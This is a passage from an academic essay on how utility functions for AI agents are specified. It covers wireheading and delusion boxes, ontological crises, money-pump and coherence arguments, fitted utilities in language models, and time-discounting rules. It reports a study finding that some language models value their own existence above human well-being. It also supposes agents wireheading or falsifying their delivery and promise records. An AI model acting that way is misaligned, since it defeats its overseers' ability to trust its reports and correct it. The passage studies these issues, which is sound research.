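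Hibbard acknowledges that he demonstrates the approach with examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. He also points out that an agent in a deterministic environment gains nothing from further observation once it has learned an accurate model. A designer who knows nothing about the environment cannot write a specification, and even a sensible specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, in which case the agent either fails or keeps searching. Learning the model is also difficult because no known algorithm finds the best program, and a run of coincidences could lead the agent to a wrong one. A wrong model can have worse consequences than wireheading. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard remarks that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his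 hair.

### A utility function for each environment

Hibbard's agent commits to one model, whereas Alex Mennen's *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* keeps AIXI's whole mixture of programs and lets utility depend on which program is the true environment. The post replies to Heinisch, whose agent applies a single utility function to the complete history of actions and percepts. Mennen objects that such a function still depends only on what the agent can see. The function could penalise actions that look like wireheading, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the list of penalties.

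In Mennen's version, the utility function takes a program and a sequence of actions as its inputs. A deterministic program and a full list of actions settle everything that happens in that program's world, including events the agent never perceives. Mennen moves the utility inside AIXI's sum over programs, so that a complete history *h* contributes

Σ_q 2^(−|q|) × U(q, a₁a₂…aₘ)

to the value of a plan. The sum covers the programs that would produce the percepts in *h* in response to those actions, and *m* is the horizon. Mennen assumes that *U* is bounded, since the sum might not converge otherwise.

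Suppose two programs fit everything the robot has seen. In the world described by the 10-bit program, the robot has left a parcel in the real mail room. In the world described by the 11-bit program, it has left the parcel in front of a screen showing the mail room. The percepts are identical, but *U* can give the first world a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 0. The 10-bit program has twice the weight of the 11-bit one, so the robot's expected utility is 2/3.

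This example works only if the hypotheses are programs with inner workings. If a hypothesis were only a list of probabilities for percepts, two worlds that always looked alike to the agent would count as one hypothesis, and the utility function could not distinguish the mail room from the screen.

Heinisch showed that Mennen's version still has the same expressive power as a single function over histories. For any agent of one kind, there is an agent of the other kind that always makes the same choices. One direction of the proof is trivial, because we can assign a single function *u* to every environment.

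For the other direction, let ν be a possible environment with starting weight *w*(ν), let ν(h) be the probability it gives to the percepts in *h*, and let *u*_ν be its own utility function. We can then define a single function as the average of all these utilities, weighted by how probable each environment is after *h*:

u(h) = Σ w(ν) × ν(h) × u_ν(h) / ξ(h)

Here ξ(h) = Σ w(ν) × ν(h) is the total probability that the mixture gives to the history. When the agent calculates expected utility, it multiplies *u*(h) by ξ(h), which cancels the ξ(h) in *u*(h) and leaves the sum over environments that Mennen's agent would use. In the example, the single function gives the robot's history a utility of 2/3, and the robot makes the same choices as before.

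A function over histories can therefore produce the behaviour of an agent that cares about things it cannot see. The function has to take the agent's actions into account, and it incorporates the agent's prior beliefs about which unseen world produced a given history. Mennen's form separates beliefs from values, so a designer can say what is good in each world without working out how likely each world is.

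The conversion can also make the utility function harder to compute. A function is enumerable if some program can produce estimates of it that never decrease and that converge to the right value. It is only approximable if the estimates converge but may rise and fall before they do. A family of enumerable functions, one for each environment, may turn into a single function that is only approximable, because the conversion divides by ξ(h), which no program can compute exactly.

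For example, given the robot's history, a program that searches for hypotheses might first find only the 10-bit world and estimate the utility at 1. After finding the 11-bit world, it would lower the estimate to 0.67. If it then found a 12-bit world in which the parcel was really in the mail room, it would raise the estimate to 0.71. Converting in the other direction preserves enumerability, since a single enumerable function supplies an enumerable function for every environment. Heinisch tentatively favours the environment-specific form for this reason. The advantage is modest because neither agent is computable.

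Mennen writes that this formulation carries no danger of wireheading. Heinisch's result on delusion boxes makes the necessary assumption explicit. She supposes that the designer has identified every environment in which a certain action builds a delusion box, and has given that action zero utility in all of them. The agent will then take the action only if it is useful in some other environment that seems likely. The proof is sound, but identifying the environments where the action builds a delusion box is most of the difficulty. The designer would need a rule that finds any delusion box, as well as the parcel, inside arbitrary computer code. Heinisch imagines designers who try to reward the rescue of a damsel in distress and get an agent that saves a princess in a video game.

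### Models chosen for their predictions

Even with a perfect rule for finding parcels inside programs, Mennen's proposal may not work as intended if the real environment is not one of the programs in the mixture. When it is one of them, the agent evaluates its utility function on the true state of the world, among others. But no program in the mixture matches an environment that is uncomputable or at least as complex as the agent. AIXI could still predict percepts very well in such an environment, since some programs will approximate it closely enough, but the agent would evaluate its utility function only on those approximations. They gain weight by predicting percepts well, whether or not they preserve what the utility function depends on.

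Suppose the parcels contain medicine, and the robot should deliver it undamaged. One approximate model represents every parcel as a plain box but describes the building's lighting very precisely, so it gives each camera image that occurs a probability of 0.99. Another describes the medicine correctly but the lighting less precisely, and gives each image a probability of 0.95. After 500 images, the first model's weight relative to the second has grown by a factor of about 900 million. Even if the first model is 20 bits longer, which reduces its relative weight by a factor of about a million, the robot will rely almost entirely on that model, which doesn't represent the medicine at all. Hibbard's agent has the same problem, because it also chooses its model by length and by how well it fits the history.

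A model that is nearly right about percepts may still be wrong about utility. For some utility functions it would be nearly right about both, but that has to be argued separately. It is most plausible when utility depends on things that often affect what the agent perceives. A robot that regularly opened parcels would soon need a model that included medicine in order to predict its percepts. Its model could omit things that seldom affect its percepts for a long time, however much they mattered to the people who sent the parcels.

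### When the agent replaces its model

A designer might avoid the search for parcels in unfamiliar code by writing the first model by hand and defining utility over its states. The difficulty returns when the agent learns enough to adopt a better model. This is usually called an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of states or objects that a model contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its utility function refers to the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model, which may contain no clearly defined atoms, the function no longer has anything to apply to.

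A utility function over percepts would avoid the crisis, because an agent's possible percepts stay the same when its model changes. Like Mennen, de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, since designers care about the agent's effects on the world. He proposes translating the old utility function into the new model instead.

His method applies to models with a finite number of hidden states. It uses a map, φ, that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The utility of a new state *s*′ is then the average utility of the old states it corresponds to:

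U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) × U_old(s)

To find φ, de Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that make the two models as interchangeable as possible. If a state in the new model is translated into the old model, the old model is used to predict the result of an action, and that result is translated back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models' predictions of what the agent will perceive should also match. The method adds up the discrepancies, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, and selects the maps with the smallest total.

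He tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. The agent can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. A search program started from random maps and improved them in small steps. It got stuck at several different solutions, and the best result of ten runs matched the positions as in the second column below. The third column gives the translated utilities for the agent's actual goal. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, in which the old positions had utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3:

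| New position | Matching old position | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right added 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

For the original goal, the agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The result for the graded goal is less natural. Every step to the right used to add the same amount of utility, but now the steps at the two ends of the corridor add 1 and the steps in the middle add 0.5. With a much finer model, a map could send ten neighbouring positions to a single old one. The agent would then be indifferent among all ten but gain a full point by taking one more step. A designer could instead ask for the smoothest utility function that agrees with the old one on average, but preferring smoothness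 is a further value judgement that neither model supplies.

The objection about models chosen for their predictions also applies to the map. The method deliberately ignores the states' labels and considers only what the states lead to and what the agent perceives in them. Suppose the old model has one state in which a sealed bottle contains medicine and another in which it contains sugar pills, and the agent can never tell the difference. The two states have the same role in the model, so swapping them leaves the total discrepancy unchanged. The map may therefore match the new medicine state to the old sugar-pill state and reverse the agent's preference between medicine and sugar pills.

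In practice, de Blanc expects that a programmer would write one utility function for a model that people can understand, then translate it automatically into many other models before turning the agent on. This would produce a family of utility functions like Mennen's without anyone writing each one. He describes his method as ad hoc and as needing too much computation for large models. It also assumes the agent keeps the same sensors and motors. He leaves continuous models to later work, so the method cannot yet translate the temperature-controlling agent's utility function into a model based on quantum physics.

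## Utility over states or over whole histories, and what the model rules out

A utility function over states assigns a number to the state of the world at one moment. A utility function over histories assigns a number to the whole sequence of events up to that moment, including the agent's own actions. Any function over states can be rewritten as a function over histories that depends only on the last state. But some functions over histories can't be rewritten as functions over states, because they assign different values to histories that end in the same state.

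Suppose Ana and Ben both want the office's last box of paper. In one history, the parcel robot promises the box to Ana and then gives it to Ben. In another, it makes no promise and gives the box to Ben. By the end of the first history, Ana has forgotten the conversation and the robot has cleared its memory, so both histories end in the same state, with the box on Ben's desk and no trace of a promise. A function over states must give both histories the same utility, but a function over histories can give 10 to the one without a promise and 4 to the one in which the robot broke its word.

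### Adding the past to the state

A designer can turn a function over histories into a function over states by adding a record of the past to each state. For the promise to Ana, one extra variable is enough, with four values: not made, outstanding, kept and broken. The two histories now end in different states, and a function over states can score them 10 and 4.

The main drawback is the number of states. If the robot has 20 possible locations, tracking promises to ten people multiplies its 20 states by 4¹⁰, to about 21 million. If utility might depend on anything in the past, the state has to contain the entire history. With 5 actions and 20 percepts, there are 100 possible histories after one step and 10²⁰ after ten. Such a state never occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn what an action does by counting its past outcomes in the same state. It needs a further assumption about which histories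 resemble each other.

Designers therefore usually add to the state only the parts of the past that matter for the decision. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) does this for repeated games, using states that include the number of rounds left and whatever the agent needs to know about earlier rounds, such as its previous action.

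The added variable is correct by definition, but a robot whose utility depended on a physical log of promises could delete entries, just as one whose utility depends on its delivery records can add false ones.

### A utility function for every policy

Functions over histories are so flexible that every policy maximises one of them. Take any policy π that gives one definite action for each history. Let *h* be the history so far and *a* the action the agent takes next, and define

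u(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets the maximum score of 1 at every step, whether π is a policy of delivering parcels or of driving into a wall all day.

The construction needs a small change if the agent's life can end early. Suppose π sends the robot down a lift shaft at the third of ten steps. Following π scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 before the robot is destroyed. Departing from π only at the third step scores 2 + 0 + 7 = 9, so π is no longer the best policy. Scoring every step after the first departure as 0 fixes this. Departing at the third step then scores only 2, so the robot does best by following π into the shaft.

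An even simpler function gives every history the same utility, so every policy maximises it, including random ones. A function over states can also be constant, so restricting utility to states does not by itself rule out any behaviour.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the construction to oppose a common argument that a sufficiently capable AI system will maximise expected utility, so it will pursue goals and may therefore be dangerous. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs Shah's objection as follows. Any observable behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, a creature that only twitches on the ground might be maximising a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. We therefore can't predict what a creature will do just from knowing that it maximises expected utility. In particular, we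 can't infer that it will be goal-directed, in the everyday sense of behaving similarly across situations and gathering resources.

The logic is sound, and *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts it but maintains that the argument misses a connection between coherent preferences and goals. To predict an agent's actions from the model, an observer has to add assumptions about its possible utility functions and its beliefs, since either can change what it does.

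### A money pump

Money-pump arguments try to show that a competent agent cannot have certain preferences, because they would lead it to pay repeatedly for nothing. Suppose the parcel robot can park in a red, a green or a blue bay, and each move between bays uses one unit of battery charge. The argument has six premises:

1. The robot's preferences go in a circle. At equal charge, it prefers the green bay to the red one, the blue bay to the green one, and the red bay to the blue one.
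2. In any given bay it prefers more charge to less, but it would give up one unit of charge to satisfy any of its preferences between bays.
3. It cares only about which bay it is in and how much charge it has.
4. It moves whenever it prefers the new state to its present one, without considering its earlier or later moves.
5. It gets the chance to move from red to green, then to blue, then back to red.
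6. A competent agent does not make a series of choices that leaves it with something worse, by its own standard, than it could have kept.

The robot starts in the red bay with 100 units of charge. It moves to the green bay with 99, then to the blue bay with 98, then back to the red bay with 97. By premise 2, it is now worse off than if it had stayed there. A competent agent that satisfies premises 2 to 5 therefore cannot have the circular preferences in premise 1.

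The same example shows why no utility function over states can represent these preferences. It would need to satisfy

u(red, 100) < u(green, 99) < u(blue, 98) < u(red, 97) < u(red, 100)

and no number is less than itself. For preferences over states, the argument thus excludes a pattern that a utility function also excludes. An observer who saw only the three moves could not identify that pattern, though, because a robot that was indifferent between all bays and all levels of charge might make the same moves and lose nothing it cared about.

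Premise 4 is stronger than it looks. Suppose the robot plans ahead and knows that refusing a move ends the sequence. It can predict that it would move from the blue bay with 98 units to the red bay with 97. It prefers the green bay with 99, so it will stop at green. It also prefers green with 99 to red with 100, so it makes the first move and no others. A planning robot with circular preferences therefore avoids this pump. Philosophers have had to construct more elaborate sequences to exploit agents that know every offer in advance.

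### Why the argument does not constrain histories

Premise 3 fails if the robot cares about where it has been. A traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home ends up in the same place with less money. As Grace points out, the airline has not exploited the traveller if they wanted to visit Paris for a while. Similarly, the robot might give a utility of 10 to a tour of all three bays and 0 to staying in the red one. In that case, it has used three units of charge to get a tour it wanted.

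However long we watch the robot, its movements alone cannot show that its preferences over histories are inconsistent. Parking in the green bay at one o'clock, after a morning in the red bay, belongs to a different history from parking there at two o'clock. An agent never faces the same pair of histories twice, so an observer can always describe its choices in a way that contains no circle. A defender of the argument could instead ask the robot what it cares about or examine how it works inside.

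The money pump can therefore support a conclusion about an agent's goals only if there is separate evidence that the agent cares about outcomes. For AI systems, training may provide some of that evidence. If developers reward a system according to the state of the world at the end of a task, training will tend to eliminate policies that waste battery charge by driving in circles, even though each of those policies maximises some function over histories. This seems a good reason to expect many trained systems to care about outcomes, but it comes from how people train AI. The money pump adds only that an agent with circular preferences between outcomes can lose resources by acting on them.

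### Preferences with gaps

Even for an agent that cares only about outcomes, money pumps may not establish that it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires all four axioms, and the parking example supports only transitivity. EJT argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that an agent risks choosing something worse than it could have had unless it maximises expected utility. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not mention such losses. Researchers have to defend its axioms with money-pump arguments, which depend on further assumptions that may be false.

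EJT concentrates on completeness, the axiom that, for any two options, an agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. If they still have no preference after the dollar is added, they have a preferential gap, meaning they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent. They would still pick one if they had to, so making a choice does not show that their preferences are complete.

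In the money pump for completeness, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar, can swap them for the album, and can then swap the album for the egg alone. It has a gap at each swap, so it might accept both and end up a dollar poorer, but its preferences don't force it to. EJT proposes a rule that avoids the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar, it therefore keeps the album.

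This rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the offers and its own later choices. Suppose the agent turned down A to choose between B and C. It would not have done so if both were worse than A. If B is worse than A, the rule forbids B and so requires C. But C cannot be worse than B, because by transitivity it would then also be worse than A, and the agent would not have turned A down.

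An agent that follows the rule cares only about what it ends up with, but its choices still depend on its history. It keeps the album if it has turned down the egg plus a dollar, but might exchange the album for the egg if it has not. By the any-policy construction, some utility function over histories would produce the same choices. This is consistent with EJT's claim that no utility function can represent the agent's preferences, including the gaps, because the construction reproduces only the choices.

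The weakness also affects the arguments for the other axioms. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has published money-pump arguments for all four, but EJT notes that those for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. The money pump for continuity also does the agent less harm. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk of some terrible outcome, and another penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Many people would find this odd, but the agent gets something it wants for its penny and suffers no guaranteed loss.

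### Pressure towards coherence

Grace accepts that any behaviour could be coherent, but argues that coherence can still make some kinds of behaviour more likely than others. She also argues that coherence depends on an agent's internal preferences as well as its behaviour. An observer may be able to invent a utility function that fits the behaviour even when the agent's actual preferences conflict.

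In one of her examples, an assistant program offers to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then agrees to pay $7 for a membership that adds morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership that includes morning classes but does not allow morning visits. If the program likes agreeing to things, its choices are coherent. But if it prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs these preferences differently in different comparisons, it is wasting money that it would rather keep, and so has a reason to change.

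Grace compares this to two couples sitting in parked cars. One couple is enjoying a rest, while the other can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. The cars look the same from outside, but we would expect the second car to drive off once the couple agrees.

An agent with inconsistent preferences might revise them, its designers might correct it, or more consistent competitors might outperform it. Grace expects the revised agent to resemble the original. If it once treated a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls, it will probably settle on a value such as twelve. It is much less likely to start valuing one exact sequence of trades for its own sake. She tentatively concludes that becoming more coherent usually makes an agent more goal-directed, because it stops working against itself.

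It is unclear how strong this pressure is. Grace observes that people still violate the axioms in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, and that the argument may not apply to a creature with no preferences beyond its tendencies to act. Successful institutions can also have circular preferences. Suppose three directors rank projects X, Y and Z in the orders XYZ, YZX and ZXY. Majorities then prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Companies still decide by majority vote, presumably because few outsiders can exploit the circle and voting has other advantages.

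Repairing preferences also has drawbacks. Exact expected-utility calculations quickly become intractable as an agent's model grows more detailed, and the agent could spend the time it takes to remove inconsistencies learning about the world instead. A more coherent version of the agent might also do things that the original would oppose. If the parking robot reversed its preference for red over blue, it would use charge to move from red to blue, a move the original would have used charge to undo. These drawbacks make it unlikely that pressure for coherence would remove every inconsistency, but it could still remove those that an agent encounters often and that waste a lot of its resources.

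### Simple utility functions

Another reply to Shah's objection is that the useful claim was always about simple utility functions. On this view, a capable agent's behaviour usually has a short explanation in terms of what it believes and wants. This claim does rule something out, because it would be false if most capable agents' behaviour had no such explanation.

Suppose a building has 1,000 junctions and the robot can leave each one in four directions. A table of its choices needs two bits per junction, or 2,000 bits, so there are 2²⁰⁰⁰ possible tables. If an observer already has a map, "take the shortest route to junction 417" needs only about 10 more bits to identify the destination. If every shortest route is unique, at most 1,000 of the tables can be explained this way. If the robot's choices matched one of these, that would be strong evidence that a goal explains its behaviour.

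We can also use a goal to predict behaviour in new situations. If someone closes a corridor, we can predict from the goal which detour the robot will take, while the old table may send it into the barrier. We often explain people's behaviour by their goals, especially when they have time to think about an unfamiliar problem and can't rely much on habit.

However, simplicity alone does not exclude the kind of behaviour Shah had in mind. "Drive north at every junction" is a very short policy, and the function that scores 1 for driving north and 0 otherwise is almost as short, because the any-policy construction adds only a few words to a description of the policy. A better test is whether a utility function over outcomes gives a shorter explanation than describing the policy directly. The delivery robot passes, since a destination replaces a long table, but the robot that always drives north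 fails because no explanation is shorter than "drive north".

Many rules that people follow are also simpler as policies than as utilities over outcomes. "Keep your promises" is a short policy, but a utility function over states needs the extra variables described earlier to represent it. The simplicity reply would therefore do badly as a universal description of people.

The reply also needs separate evidence, because none of the money pump's premises concerns simplicity. Physical limits provide some support, since no machine could store an arbitrary table covering every possible history. A real agent's policy must therefore have some compact description, but this could be a set of habits as easily as a goal. Whether goals give the best explanation has to be tested empirically for each type of agent.

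### Utilities fitted to language models

Researchers have begun to study this question in large language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models to choose between two descriptions of the world at a time, answering only "A" or "B". The 500 descriptions included "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The researchers repeated questions and swapped the order of the options, then calculated how often a model chose each description.

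They fitted these frequencies with a Thurstonian model, which assumes that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average. For outcome *x*, let μ(x) be the average utility and σ²(x) the variance, a measure of how widely the utility varies. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is then

P(x over y) = Φ([μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)])

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model predicts that *x* will win 84 per cent of the time. If the averages are equal, it predicts 50 per cent.

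This model cannot fit every pattern of choices. Suppose a language model chose the parrot over a bicycle, the bicycle over a piano and the piano over the parrot, each 90 per cent of the time. To fit these choices, the parrot's average would have to be higher than the bicycle's, the bicycle's higher than the piano's and the piano's higher than the parrot's, which is impossible. Mazeika and colleagues looked for such circles by sampling sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the probability that a set formed a circle was below 1 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if every answer were decided by a coin toss. Models with higher scores on a general-knowledge test had fewer circles, and larger models also expressed more definite preferences.

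The result is informative because the questions concern states of the world. Allowing a separate utility for every answer in its full context would have guaranteed a perfect fit. The Thurstonian model instead uses two numbers per outcome, or 1,000 in total, to account for 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked about only the most informative pairs and tested the fitted utilities against the models' preferences. A good fit under these conditions is evidence that a fairly simple ranking explains the answers.

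Mazeika and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". They report that some models value their own existence above human well-being. They also changed a model's utilities to match the views of a citizens' assembly, and found that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new scenarios. This suggests that the model's answers have a common source within it, since a model that had memorised each answer separately would be unlikely to carry the change over.

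The forced choice leaves some doubt about what the fitted numbers measure. Because the researchers showed each pair in both orders, a language model that always answered "A" would choose every outcome half the time. The Thurstonian model would then give all outcomes equal average utility, although the language model might have ignored the question. A milder bias towards one position would pull the results towards 50 per cent and make real preferences look weaker.

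Forced choices also hide preferential gaps. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that a person who has to choose between two answers from a language model, but finds them incomparable, can appear irrational, because the person may choose at random and later reverse the choice. The same problem could affect a language model that has to answer "A" or "B". A gap would then appear in the fitted utilities as near-indifference or high variance. Researchers could look for gaps by improving one option slightly, as with the egg and the extra dollar, and checking whether the answers change.

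The fitted numbers also differ from von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whose spacing depends on which gambles an agent would accept. The spacing of Thurstonian utilities depends instead on how consistently the model chooses. A model might always prefer $11 to $10, which would put the two amounts far apart on the Thurstonian scale, yet refuse any serious risk for the extra dollar. The fitted numbers can guide choices under uncertainty only if a gamble's utility equals the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by probability, and a consistent ranking of the outcomes does not guarantee this.

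Later work gives further reasons for caution. Abels and colleagues review studies from 2025 and 2026 in which language models' choices changed with the order of options, how the question was asked, the assigned persona and how the task was presented. Their own experiments test whether preferences measured with questions predict behaviour in three games where individual and group interests can conflict. In these games, players decide how much to contribute to a public good, face a shared risk, or draw on a common resource.

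The researchers gave language models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities. They then estimated how much weight each model placed on its own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, once from the games and once from 15 standard tests of preferences. Since an agent might care about the future but plan badly, they also estimated several features of its decision-making, including how often it looked only one step ahead, how strongly it tended to repeat actions and how often it made choices unrelated to their value.

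Preferences estimated from the standard tests did not consistently predict how the language models played. Models of behaviour fitted to one game still had some predictive value in the others. These models predicted new choices better when the researchers estimated preferences and decision-making together instead of assuming perfect planning. The instructions had a broad effect in the intended direction, but the estimated weights varied between games and between language models.

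These results limit what a good fit can show about whether a model calculates utility internally. Chess ratings also predict the result of a contest from the difference between two numbers, and they can be accurate even though no player has a part that computes the rating. A language model could similarly rank outcomes consistently by reproducing patterns in how people write about parrots and property rights. Mazeika and colleagues do claim that models have internal structures through which they rank outcomes and make choices. To identify such a structure as a utility calculator, researchers would need to show that changing it changes the model's actions as well as its answers to questions.

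If a single fixed utility function determined both answers and actions, preferences measured by the standard tests should predict play in the games fairly well. They don't do so consistently, which counts against this simple picture, although the tests may also have measured the preferences badly. The transfer between games is more favourable to the picture, but it doesn't isolate a utility function, because the fitted models include habits of decision-making as well as preferences. A language model that tends to repeat its last action may do so in all three games, whatever its preferences.

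## Adding up utility over a lifespan

A utility function over histories can assign any number to any sequence of events, but no designer could write out a separate number for every possible life. Most models therefore give each time step its own score, called its instantaneous utility, and use a fixed rule to combine these scores into a value for the whole life. The discounted formula for expected utility contains one such rule, but others are possible, and the choice of rule can change which life is best.

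### Five rules

Suppose the parcel robot will run for three steps. It can get a utility of 4 at every step, 10 at the first step and 0 at the other two, or 0 at the first two steps and 13 at the last.

| Rule | Calculation | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 13 | Best life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Add every step up to the horizon | 12 | 10 | 13 | 0, 0, 13 |
| Discounted sum | Multiply by 0.5 for each step of delay, then add | 7 | 10 | 3.25 | 10, 0, 0 |
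| Average | Divide the plain sum by the number of steps | 4 | 3.33 | 4.33 | 0, 0, 13 |
| Last state only | Take the utility of the final step | 4 | 0 | 13 | 0, 0, 13 |
| Worst moment | Take the lowest utility of any step | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4, 4, 4 |

The average and the plain sum rank lives of equal length the same way, so the choice between them matters only when some lives end early.

With a discounted sum, the robot's preference depends heavily on the discount factor. If the factor is below about 0.82, the robot prefers 10, 0, 0. Between about 0.82 and 0.92 it prefers 4, 4, 4, and above that it prefers 0, 0, 13. A factor of 0.9, for instance, gives the lives in the table values of 10.84, 10 and 10.53. Two designers who both chose discounting but used different factors could therefore build robots that prefer quite different lives.

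Counting only the last state suits a job judged by its result, such as assembling a shelf, but it gives the robot no reason to avoid damage that leaves no trace in the last state. The worst-moment rule might suit a cooling system that must never overheat, but after one very bad step, the robot has no reason to do better later. For example, after a step with a utility of 0, it would be indifferent between a future of 10s and a future of 0s.

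For lives of a known length, every rule in the table except the worst-moment rule is a weighted sum. The plain sum gives the three steps weights of 1, 1 and 1, discounting gives them 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the average gives each a third, and the last-state rule gives them 0, 0 and 1. No weights reproduce the worst-moment rule. That rule gives 10, 0, 0 the same value as 0, 0, 0, so the first step would need a weight of zero, and by the same argument so would the other two. But then 4, 4, 4 would also have the same value as 0, 0, 0, and the worst-moment rule ranks it higher.

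### What a sum assumes

In a weighted sum, the value of one step does not depend on what happens at the others. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) describes a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but dislikes eating the same thing two evenings in a row. If each pizza adds 3 and each pasta adds 2, an agent that maximises the sum will serve pizza every evening, even though the diner dislikes the repetition.

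Economists have long known that additive utility is a doubtful assumption. According to Becker and Boyd, who survey the alternatives, it came to dominate research on economic dynamics because it simplified the mathematics, and researchers set its plausibility aside to make progress.

A sum also can't represent the goal of succeeding at least once. Suppose the robot has two attempts to deliver copies of an urgent document, and a second copy would be useless. Let *b* be the amount that success at the second attempt adds to the sum. Failing and then succeeding is better than failing twice, so *b* must be greater than zero. But succeeding twice is no better than succeeding only at the first attempt, so *b* must also be zero. No fixed utilities for success and failure can satisfy both conditions.

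The mistake can change what the robot does. Suppose a careful plan guarantees exactly one delivery, while a risky plan has a 60 per cent chance of two deliveries and a 40 per cent chance of none. If each delivery adds 1, the risky plan has an expected sum of 1.2 and the careful plan has 1, so the robot chooses the risky plan. That gives it a 40 per cent chance of failing at the actual goal, which the careful plan was certain to achieve.

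As with the promise to Ana, the designer can fix this by adding a record to the state. If the state includes whether a copy has already arrived, the utility function can give 1 to the first delivery and 0 to any later one. Lattimore and Hutter solve the diner's problem in a similar way, by letting the current state show what the diner ate last, so a second pizza can earn less than the first.

### Koopmans's axioms

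The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms show when an agent's choices between gambles fit an expected utility. Economists wanted a similar account of choices over time, so that they could justify discounting by more basic features of preference. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, considered endless programmes of consumption. He showed that a few simple postulates imply impatience, a preference for having good things sooner, at least for certain broad classes of programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* explains them through a social planner for whom each period is a generation. In plain words, the postulates are:

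- Continuity: a very small change in a programme changes its utility only slightly.
- Sensitivity: some change in the first period alone makes a difference to the programme's utility.
- Non-complementarity: the planner's ranking of options for the first period does not depend on what comes later, and the ranking of later programmes does not depend on the first period.
- Stationarity: if two programmes have the same first period, the planner ranks them as it would if that period were removed and everything else happened one period sooner.
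- Boundedness: there is a best programme and a worst one.

Non-complementarity rules out the diner's preferences. Stationarity makes the discount factor the same at every step. Suppose an agent is indifferent between 9 at the first step and 10 at the second, so the second step has 0.9 times the weight of the first. By stationarity, it must also be indifferent between 9 at the second step and 10 at the third. The third step therefore has 0.9 times the weight of the second, or 0.81 times the weight of the first, and so on.

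*Koopmans’ constant discounting for intertemporal choice* (Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker, 2008) points out some technical faults in Koopmans's analysis. He never specified which programmes the preferences covered, and his axioms unintentionally limited how large utility could be. In the paper's corrected theorem, a discounted sum represents an agent's preferences exactly when they satisfy stationarity, initial-tradeoff independence and some technical conditions. Initial-tradeoff independence requires that trade-offs between today and tomorrow do not depend on later consumption. Non-complementarity does not guarantee this, because it separates only the first period from everything that follows. One of the technical conditions is that a sufficiently remote future has little effect on preferences. The preferences also determine a unique discount factor.

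The discount factor has to be below 1 because the programmes never end. For a life of fixed length, a factor of 1 or even 1.1 would also keep the ratio between the weights of neighbouring steps constant.

Stationarity is also the axiom that people most clearly violate. In the HET Website's example, someone who prefers one apple today to two apples tomorrow would, under stationarity, also have to prefer one apple in 30 days to two apples in 31 days. Many people are impatient about today but happy to wait an extra day next month. Bleichrodt and colleagues call stationarity the most critical empirical condition in Koopmans's model and report that violations of it led economists to develop other forms of discounting.

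### The reward hypothesis

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. In reinforcement learning, this is known as the reward hypothesis. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) set out to find exactly what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between gambles whose outcomes are histories.

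If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the hypothesis is trivially true. Some function *u* assigns a utility to every history, and if the reward for each step is the change in *u*, the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. This works even for the worst-moment rule. In the life 10, 0, 0, the worst moment so far is 10, then 0, then 0, so the rewards are 10, −10 and 0, which add up to 0.

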